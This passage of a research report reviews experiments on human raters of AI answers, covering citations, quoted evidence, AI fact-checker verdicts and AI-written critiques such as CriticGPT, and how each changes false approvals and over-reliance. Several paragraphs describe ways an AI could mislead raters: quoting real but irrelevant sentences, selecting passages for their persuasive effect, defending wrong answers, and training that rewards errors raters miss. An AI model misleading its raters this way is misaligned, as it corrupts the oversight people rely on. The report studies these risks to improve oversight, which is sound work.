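| 10% | 62% | 64% |
| 25% | 58% | 61% |
| 64% | 46% | 55% |

Without citations the rate of wrong approvals would be 60%, so citations can lower or raise it depending on how often raters open them. If every source contradicts the wrong answer, citations reduce wrong approvals once raters open more than 17% of them. If only half the sources do, the threshold is 33%. At an opening rate of 25%, close to the one in the experiment with Theta, citations would reduce wrong approvals in the first case but increase them in the second.

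The weakest assumption is the rise from 60% to 65% for unopened citations. The evidence for it is trust ratings and votes, and Kim and colleagues found no such rise in what people accepted. If unopened citations don't affect verdicts, adding citations won't increase wrong approvals unless raters open sources that repeat the mistake. The rise in trust could also come entirely from correct answers, where it would be welcome. Ding and colleagues and Miroyan and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

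Poor citations can also make raters reject correct answers. In the video calls, some people lost confidence when links didn't open or contained nothing relevant. That reaction is reasonable, but a bad link is weak evidence that an answer is false. A rater who rejected every sentence that its citations didn't fully support would have rejected 48.5% of the sentences in the 2023 audit, including any true ones that were poorly cited.

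### Links, quotes and automatic checks

Developers can save raters some of the checking by showing them the relevant passage. This approach goes back to *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that used a web browser and human feedback, and to GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite answers a question and quotes a source as evidence. Software confirms that the quote appears word for word in the source, and people judge whether it supports the answer. GopherCite's developers used these judgments to train a reward model, which they then used to choose among answers, to train the system further and to make it decline questions when its best answer scored poorly.

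The exact-match check prevents a model from fooling raters with invented quotations. In the reading task described earlier, where a model invented statistics about open access, software could have rejected the false quotations before any rater saw them. But a model can still mislead raters with a real quote. For example, if the article on deflation contains the sentence "Governments can raise spending and cut taxes," a model could quote it to support the answer about inflation.

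| Display | What the rater sees | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Link only | The address of the article | The rater finds the mistake only by opening the article |
| Exact quote | The sentence about spending and taxes | The quote seems to support the wrong answer |
| Quote with context | The same sentence under a heading about deflation | The rater can see the mismatch without opening anything |
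| Automatic support check | A label such as "supported" | The label may be wrong if the checker read only the sentence |

In this example the bare quote could be worse than the link, because it looks like proof and gives the rater less reason to open the article. Adding context fixes that but gives the rater more to read. For a claim about a single number, such as the population of Brazil, a short quote with the source's name may be enough.

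None of the experiments above compared these four displays, but one result suggests that showing contradictions on the screen would help people catch wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil gave a population of 213 million out of a total of 430 million but concluded that this was more than two-thirds. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. The result also suggests that quotes can only help so much, since people usually accepted these answers even though the text in front of them contradicted the answer.

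Automatic support checks have become more common since GopherCite. Miroyan and colleagues used one to label citations for their analysis. Google built one for users that colors passages green if a web search finds similar content and orange if it finds different content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral imitated this display by hand for another group in their experiment. People trusted the colored answers 0.16 points less than plain ones and spent about five seconds less on each. Orange passages alone lowered trust more than a mix of both colors.

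The drop in trust doesn't show whether people got better at spotting doubtful claims. They also took less time, possibly because some relied on the colors instead of reading for themselves.

Whichever display a team chooses, the response form should ask separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. A rater can then record that an answer accurately repeats a false source, or that it is correct but cites the wrong page. With a single score, a well-cited mistake may earn the same reward as a well-cited fact. If the raters' job doesn't involve sources, a team can hide the citations, as Miroyan and colleagues did when they compared a model with and without web search in Arena's general chat section. Hiding citations prevents them from swaying the vote but also removes the easiest way to check the answer.

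## Should raters see an AI checker's evidence, its reasoning or its verdict?

Evidence is the safest of the three to show. Quotations that a checker finds tend to help raters and seem to do little harm even when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from them. The checker's reasoning and verdict help more when they are right, but raters also follow them when they are wrong. In the most detailed study of this, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed different parts of a checker's output to different raters.

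### What the checker produces

The study's 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. To check them, the researchers trained another version of Gemini on demonstrations by people who had learned to verify facts. The checker breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they show about each claim, and gives a verdict. Its output for a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C looks roughly like this:

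| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Pages found for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
| Evidence | A quotation giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries, and another giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg |
| Reasoning | 100 g covers more than a day's need, so strawberries are a good source |
| Verdicts | "Accurate" for each claim and for the whole sentence |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

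Jain and colleagues calculated the confidence score by running the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarding badly formatted runs, which left 33 on average. They took the majority verdict as the checker's verdict and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence, which therefore lies between 50% and 100%.

The strawberry example also shows that raters can't notice a conflict between sources unless they see the quotations. The reasoning about the amount uses only the 58.8 mg figure, but another of the selected quotations gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The verdict is probably right anyway.

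### Routing by the checker's confidence

Over the full set, the checker was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 crowdworkers who rated the sentences with web access but without the checker were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. However, the majority vote was more accurate than the checker on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less. It got 71.3% of those right, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

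A team can use this difference by accepting the checker's verdict when its confidence is above 62% and asking people about the rest. From the published figures, the checker was right about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences. If $h$ is the accuracy of people's verdicts on the 280, then

$$\text{routed accuracy} = \frac{1638 \times 92.4\% + 280 \times h}{1918}$$

With $h$ at 71.3%, this gives 89.3%, which is better than either the checker or the raters alone, and people have to judge only about one sentence in seven.

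Even if people judged all 280 routed sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would reach only 93.5%, because about 125 of the checker's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, and no rater would see those. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, the model would keep being rewarded for the false sentences the checker had accepted.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a similar study with the newer model GPT-5-mini, set some items aside for calibration. It left one set of factual questions out of the routing test because the model already got 98.3% of them right. As checkers improve, routing will leave fewer and fewer items for people to judge.

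### What each display did to accuracy

Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, to find out which outputs help on the low-confidence sentences. One group had no aid, another saw the search results, and a third saw the search results with the selected evidence. Six groups saw some mix of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. Everyone could do their own research, and the screen showed warnings in several places that the checker's output might be misleading.

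| Shown to raters | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

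The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row. One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears several times elsewhere and is the only value that fits the separate results for cases where the checker was right and cases where it was wrong.

The checker was right about 169 of these sentences and wrong about 111. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts would get about 25 more of the 169 right but 18 fewer of the 111, a net gain of about 7. Raters who saw the evidence without a conclusion would get about 14 more of the 169 right and 3 more of the 111, a gain of about 17. A checker can misread a sound quotation, and a rater who sees only the quotation may still reach the right answer.

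The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Raters' accuracy dropped when they saw wrong verdicts together with the reasoning (p < 0.001). The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak when nine displays are each compared with no aid, and evidence didn't do significantly better than most of the other displays.

Raters who saw a verdict and its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though the checker's confidence was at most 62% on all 280 sentences and the screen presented this as low. For raters who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

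### Which errors over-reliance causes

A rater who follows a wrong verdict may approve a false sentence or reject a true one. The mix of these errors among the 18 additional mistakes depends on which way the checker tends to err. Without a breakdown of the two, we can't tell which display lets the fewest false sentences through.

Other experiments have found both effects. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, crowdworkers who saw a language model's labels and explanations tended to overestimate how truthful statements were. Wrong labels misled them, although they reported less confidence when relying on the model led them to make mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested a language model's fact-checks of political headlines in a randomized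 experiment. The model was good at flagging false headlines, but its checks sometimes lowered trust in true headlines and raised belief in dubious ones, according to Dolan (2025) in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

A team that mainly wants to avoid false approvals could set its checker to flag more sentences. Raters who rely on the checker too much would then make more false rejections, which are less dangerous in some settings but still train a model to avoid correct answers.

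### Practice, pay and majority votes

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with about 470 people per condition, drawn from the same pool. By then the raters had more practice at fact-checking, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing them the AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

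Experienced raters may have become good at finding the same evidence themselves, or the people who kept coming back may have been better raters to begin with. Either way, a display that helps new raters may be useless or harmful a few months later.

Paying for accuracy didn't remove over-reliance either. In another version, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. With this bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Among raters offered the bonus, overall accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

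These later results also change how to read the study's headline figure, a routed accuracy of 91.3%. The table shows how accuracy on all 1,918 sentences depends on who judged the 280. All human verdicts are majority votes.

| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| The checker | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, in a study open to all earlier participants | 91.3% |
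| Unaided raters, last wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, last wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output, last wave | 88.9% |

The evidence may explain less of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% than Jain and colleagues claim because, as they point out, many of the raters who saw it had done the task before. In the last wave, where both groups worked at the same time, the difference was 0.2 points. That wave had fewer ratings per sentence, so its totals aren't comparable with the 91.3%, but the two groups within it can be compared fairly. The gain over the checker alone is better supported, since it appeared in both waves, even with unaided raters.

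Much of that gain came from combining several people's judgments. In the study that produced the 91.3%, single raters judged 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly and the majority vote judged 84.5% correctly, a bigger improvement than any display achieved. Voting works best when raters make different mistakes, but raters who follow the same wrong AI verdict make the same mistake. The last wave's results are consistent with this. With each display's best threshold, voting added 0.8 points to the routed total when raters saw evidence and only 0.2 when they saw the full output.

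### Passages or explanations in two other studies

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at the Australian research agency CSIRO measured something closer to a false positive rate. They gave 162 crowdworkers 15 answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and another saw an AI-written explanation.

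The published results give overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. With 70% of the answers correct, and $t$ and $f$ again the shares of correct and wrong answers that people approved,

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7t + 0.3f, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7t + 0.3(1-f)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $f = (\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} + 0.3)/0.6$. For the full article, acceptance was 71.5% and accuracy 85.7%, so $f$ is about 26%.

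| Shown to raters | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | Time per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 85.7% | 46 s |
| Three passages | 19% | 16% | 83.1% | 33 s |
| Explanation | 60% | 2% | 80.8% | 25 s |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, yet people with explanations approved more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. People with passages were faster and more suspicious than people with the full article, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Youden's index, which measures that ability, is about 0.65 for both groups but only 0.39 for people with explanations. People weren't aware of the problem, as all three groups were about equally confident in their verdicts and the group with explanations trusted the AI's answers most.

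This was an unusually harsh test of explanations, though. The instructions told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the researchers had told that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, but it mostly defended answers that participants thought it was checking. An honest checker would do better, so the 60% isn't a good estimate for checkers in general.

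Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the material, so the sample leaves out people who ignored it. The groups differed mainly on answers that were lists or summaries. For simple facts, such as a location, the type of support had no significant effect on accuracy. On lists and summaries, the group with passages accepted fewer answers than the group with the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and people may reject what they can't confirm.

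Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used a checker that was meant to reach the right verdict. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false, from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, some saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation based on those passages, and some saw both. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

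| Shown to raters | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), compared with 59% when they saw the claim alone. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1 minute with an explanation. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed the errors. When they weren't fooled by a wrong explanation, the reason was most often that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he had died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery.

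Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the pattern matches the one found at Google DeepMind with different people, claims and checkers.

The benefit of showing evidence depends on what people can do without it. In the study by Si and colleagues, unaided people saw only the claim and mostly guessed, so passages added 14 points. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could already search the web, and evidence added 6 points at first but made no significant difference later. Irons and colleagues compared passages with the full article, which contains everything in the passages, so passages could mainly save time. At Google DeepMind, every display slowed raters down, and search results alone took them longest.

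### When a verdict is worth showing

An accurate checker might still make it worthwhile to show a verdict. Let $g$ be the number of percentage points by which raters with a verdict or explanation beat raters with only evidence when the AI is right, and $l$ the number by which they fall behind when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, the verdict leads to higher accuracy when $ag > (1-a)l$, which means

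$$a > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

| Study | Advantage when the AI is right ($g$) | Disadvantage when it is wrong ($l$) | Verdict or explanation is better if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% of the time |
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% of the time |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% of the time |

The three thresholds are surprisingly close for such different tasks, probably partly by luck, but they help explain the results. At Google DeepMind, the checker was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that reached people, well below the threshold, so showing evidence worked better. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, just above the threshold, and the two displays worked almost equally well.

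A checker accurate enough to justify showing its verdict may not need a rater at all. In Google DeepMind's figures, raters who see the checker's reasoning and verdict are right 86% of the time when the checker is right and 45% when it is wrong. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, they would be right about 82% of the time, so a team would do better to accept the checker's verdicts directly. These raters are more accurate than the checker only when it is right less than about 76% of the time. Showing evidence instead works better when the checker is right less than 74% of the time, so showing the verdict is the best choice only between 74% and about 76%. The figures from Si and colleagues give a similarly narrow range, about 70% to 73%.

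This calculation assumes that raters' responses to right and wrong verdicts don't depend on how common each is. That may not hold, because raters who learn that a checker is nearly always right will probably follow it more. The calculation also counts false approvals and false rejections equally. A team that is more concerned about false approvals would have to redo it with separate rates for true and false sentences.

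### Showing the verdict along with the evidence

Many interfaces show the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, on the assumption that raters will use the evidence to check the verdict. This didn't prevent over-reliance at Google DeepMind, where the groups that over-relied most also had the evidence on their screens. In Si and colleagues' study, when the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw the passages and an explanation did slightly better than those who saw only the explanation, but worse than those who saw only the passages. Neither difference was statistically significant.

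Warren and colleagues found less cause for concern. All participants saw the AI's verdict and stated certainty, and could open its two documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw no real explanation. Participants judged eight claims, half of which had wrong verdicts, and for each one chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

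| Shown with the verdict and documents | Used a correct prediction | Used a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No real explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong predictions. The researchers suggest that the documents allowed people to catch bad explanations, and that explanations are easier to check when they quote specific evidence. Some participants reported spotting errors this way. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that they prevented over-reliance. Every group also saw the verdict, so the experiment tests only the effect of adding an explanation to it.

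The response options matter too, because "Do more research" lets a doubtful person avoid a decision, whereas a rater usually has to approve or reject. A participant who asked for more research on a correct prediction hadn't necessarily rejected it. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues had asked people whether each claim was true or false, but people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the question to draw attention back to the AI's output. The original question might suit a rating team better, because it led people to judge the claim for themselves.

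### Arguments for both sides

Another way to avoid steering raters is to show the case for each verdict. At Google DeepMind, showing both arguments caused no significant over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the checker was right either. Raters may have ignored the arguments because this display had twice as much text as any other. The researchers also hadn't trained the checker to argue for a given side.

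Si and colleagues' participants did read the opposing arguments, and most often sided with whichever seemed stronger. Seeing both arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting argument repeated this, and the opposing argument put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so participants would have needed the article itself to tell which was right. Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the same verdict on both sides, despite its instructions, and participants took the agreement as a sign that the verdict was right.

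In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing arguments for and against an answer slightly reduced wrong approvals, but the benefit seemed to depend on what participants knew. When participants thought they could solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of their verdicts were right with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the answer, 61.5% were right with both arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but a persuasive case for the wrong side could plausibly unsettle people who would otherwise have been right.

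### When the evidence itself misleads

Showing raters passages instead of a verdict protects them from a checker's faulty reasoning, but they can still be misled if its search misses evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten retrieved passages contained everything needed to check a claim 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, ChatGPT's verdicts were less accurate (67.6%, compared with 80.4% when nothing was missing), and so were people's.

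Raters can also trust evidence too much. Warren and colleagues removed source names so that participants wouldn't judge documents by the sources' reputations. Participants then looked for other signs of reliability, and some treated the presence of statistics as one. A checker that learned to select passages for their effect on raters could exploit this using only genuine quotations.

Selective quoting is harder to notice than made-up quotations, because every quotation may be genuine. Jain and colleagues put the full search results beneath the selected quotations, where raters could expand each query and see what the checker had left out. Raters can catch one-sided selection this way, but only if they have time to look.

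## Do AI-written critiques help raters find errors?

AI-written critiques help people find more real flaws, provided the AI is good at spotting them. It is less clear that critiques make verdicts more accurate. People also mistake some flaws the AI invented for real ones, and few experiments record how often this leads them to reject a correct answer.

### How a critique aid works

A critique identifies a specific flaw. For example, one AI summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater can check this quickly because the text names the game, but might have overlooked the omission without help.

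Two teams at OpenAI built AI models that write critiques, called critics, and tested them with human raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic for summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic for computer programs.

| Step | Summaries | Computer programs |
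|---|---|---|
| The critic looks for flaws | It writes eight short critiques | It writes 28 candidate critiques, most with several comments attached to quoted code |
| A model ranks the results | By how likely a person is to find each critique helpful | By predicted quality, with a bonus for more comments |
| The interface shows them | As a list, with scores | As a draft already filled in on the response form |
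| The rater decides | Uses, edits or ignores each critique, and adds others | Keeps, edits or deletes each comment, and adds others |

A critic can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the rater can reject each critique. But it lists only faults, and Saunders and colleagues' critic had to produce critiques even when a summary was perfect.

Ranking removes some bad critiques but doesn't necessarily bring important ones to the top. For a summary about American human rights policy, all five critiques concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals" rather than the summary's content. The ranking gave the correct suggestion 0.73 and the suggestion to add an "l" 0.13.

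### The first test

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list as many flaws as they could in a summary that answered a question about a text of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. A model wrote some of the summaries, and the same group of people wrote both honest summaries and misleading ones that tried to hide a flaw. The people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had intended, and later checked whether raters had found it and whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

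| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first row is the best evidence that the aid works, because the flaw was certainly there. Even with help, raters missed it more than half the time. They were listing flaws, not deciding whether to approve the summary, so these figures aren't false positive rates. People told to look for flaws probably also look harder than usual.

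Raters submitted more critiques in total, and the share that were valid hardly changed. The number of invalid critiques therefore also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary (calculated from the table).

Critiques led raters to give model-written summaries lower ratings. The lower ratings may have been justified, but the experiment included no summaries known to be free of flaws, so it can't show how much of the drop was warranted. Most of the additional problems that raters described were minor, usually omissions, although they also found additional serious flaws and inaccuracies.

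In an earlier trial, raters who saw critiques found more flaws without spending more time. They spent 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw no critiques or eight, but found 0.74 flaws with none and 1.31 with eight. With four critiques, they found 1.06 flaws in 5.8 minutes. The researchers also tried adding supporting quotes to each critique, which saved raters a little under a minute but didn't increase the number of flaws they found. Highlighting the longest strings of text shared by the critique and the source saved almost as much time.

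A model may also detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Saunders and colleagues used their model to choose between an honest summary and a misleading one. It chose better when it directly estimated whether each summary had a flaw than when it relied on how helpful its best critique of each seemed. A rater who sees only critiques would therefore miss some of the flaws the model detects. Critics can also catch bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to classify programs as faulty or sound, and on the tenth of cases where it was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

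### CriticGPT and code review

To obtain known errors, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The researchers also used natural bugs that raters had caught during ordinary ChatGPT training. These were less severe and easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs.

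The reviewers came from the pool of people who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

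In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a certain folder. It checked whether the file's address began with the folder's name, so a file in a similarly named folder elsewhere would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this error but exaggerated other problems in the program.

On the natural bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft left out fewer serious problems than reviewers working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. But they preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones at about the same rate, 62.8%, and the assisted reviews left out no fewer serious problems than CriticGPT's.

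The reviewers mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own. Unassisted reviewers seldom invented bugs or raised trivial complaints. CriticGPT did so much more often, and reviewers who used it fell in between. Experienced programmers with plenty of time therefore still left some of its invented bugs in the critiques.

A longer critique is more likely both to include the real bug and to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff when choosing among the 28 candidates. They picked the critique with the highest value of

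$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the score from a reward model trained on people's ratings of critiques, $h$ is the number of quoted passages that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each one. With a low bonus, the chosen critiques commented on about two passages, and with a high one, about five. The researchers say they don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

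### Errors in answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique on screen. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other people reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

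The two figures come from different sets of answers.

| | All "flawless" answers | Only those that CriticGPT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second review without a critique | 6% | Not measured |
| Second review with a critique | Not measured | 24% |

If CriticGPT flags worse answers, people would find more problems in the flagged set even without seeing a critique. For example, if an unaided second reviewer would have marked down 15% of those answers, the critique itself would explain only 9 of the 18 percentage points. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed unaided reviews of the flagged answers.

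The total number of errors found also depends on how many answers CriticGPT flags. If it flags a quarter of the "flawless" answers and assisted reviewers find problems in 24% of those, they find problems in 6% of all the "flawless" answers, as many as unaided reviewers would find by rereading everything. The advantage would then be that reviewers reread only a quarter as many answers. That would still be much less work, but the reduction comes from choosing which answers to review and doesn't require showing anyone a critique.

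None of these second reviews had a gold label, so in some of the 24%, the reviewer may have accepted a problem that CriticGPT made up. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but noted that it might not, because critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

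### Critiques in pairwise comparison

Both OpenAI teams also gave critiques to people choosing the better of two answers, and neither found a clear benefit from AI-written ones.

Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on the task of comparing answers, but later abandoned it. They used the combined judgment of five unaided people as the gold label and tested whether critiques made a single rater more likely to agree with it. Critiques written by people improved agreement significantly. Critiques written by the model sped up the comparisons, but improved agreement only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The gold label made this a difficult test. If all five people missed a flaw that a critique revealed, a rater who then chose the better answer would be marked wrong.

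McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using competition programming problems, where tests show whether a program works. Contractors saw one working program and one faulty one, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs that remained in the faulty ones.

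This critic was an early version without the search procedure, and current critics would probably do better. But the experiment resembles what happens when training favors errors that raters miss. The critic may also miss the remaining errors, particularly if the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques.

### Working from the critic's list

An AI critique can also narrow what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed programs with planted problems, and some developers started from a ChatGPT review. On average, ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted problems, and the developers who started from its review found barely any of the ones it had missed. They found no more planted problems than developers who worked alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, adds that the AI reviews led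 people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

In both code experiments, people mostly edited the list they were given. CriticGPT's list improved reviews because it was better than what reviewers could produce alone. The developers in the other study gained nothing from ChatGPT's list, which was no better than what they could produce themselves.

Critics have improved since then, but they still miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Raters who use a critic may therefore do best to focus on what an answer leaves out. Litvak didn't count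 false alarms, so we don't know how many someone would have to read through to find the 93.

### Pre-filled error marks in translation

Translation researchers have tested a shorter kind of critique, in which an AI highlights suspected errors. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) used a tool based on GPT-4 to highlight errors in translations from English to German. Professional translators then removed, changed or added highlights and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

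To test whether the translators still read the unmarked text, the researchers damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. One damaged sentence read, "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never."

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per passage | 58 s | 52 s |
| Damaged text that translators marked | 56% | 71% |
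| Damaged version scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

Translators with AI marks noticed the damaged text more often than those without them, so the marks don't seem to have stopped them from reading the rest. But their scores reflected the damage less reliably. The damage was obvious nonsense, and a subtle mistranslation that the AI left unmarked would be easier to miss. Seeing the AI fail to mark something obvious made translators more skeptical. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after.

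The number of marked errors more than tripled, to slightly above the 1.51 per passage that the AI had suggested. We can't tell from the study how many of the additional errors were real. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) addressed this question more directly at Google by adding false marks. They chose random stretches of one or two tokens that three earlier translators had all left unmarked, and labeled them as major errors. Other marks on the page were genuine, and the translators didn't know where any of them came from.

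| What translators did with the false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept them as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |

A few translators account for much of the failure to reject false marks. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German, while one kept 78.8%. A team could plant false marks to identify such raters. But random marks with no explanation should be easy to reject, and a plausible written argument for a nonexistent flaw would probably fool more people.

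Real AI marks still improved the translators' work. Riley and colleagues had people recheck human annotations, their own or others', and used the results as a substitute for gold labels. In nearly every comparison, translators who started from AI marks agreed with these rechecked annotations more than translators who started without them did, and they took 2–12% less time. On average, they deleted more than a quarter of the AI's marks and added roughly twice as many as it had supplied. Unlike the developers who worked from ChatGPT's review, they kept searching on their own, possibly because marking every error in a translation is their regular job.

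Raters given AI-written critiques would still need to find errors themselves. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report results from a 2025 competition on locating translation errors. The measure, F1, is high only if a system marks most of the erroneous text and little else. The best AI systems scored 9–13%, and human annotators scored 47%.

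An AI critic can also distort rankings by favoring output from the same or a related model. Zouhar and colleagues' GPT-4 tool ranked GPT-4's translations first, and so did the translators who worked from its error marks. The researchers recommend using different models to write the answers and to mark the errors.

### What invented flaws cost

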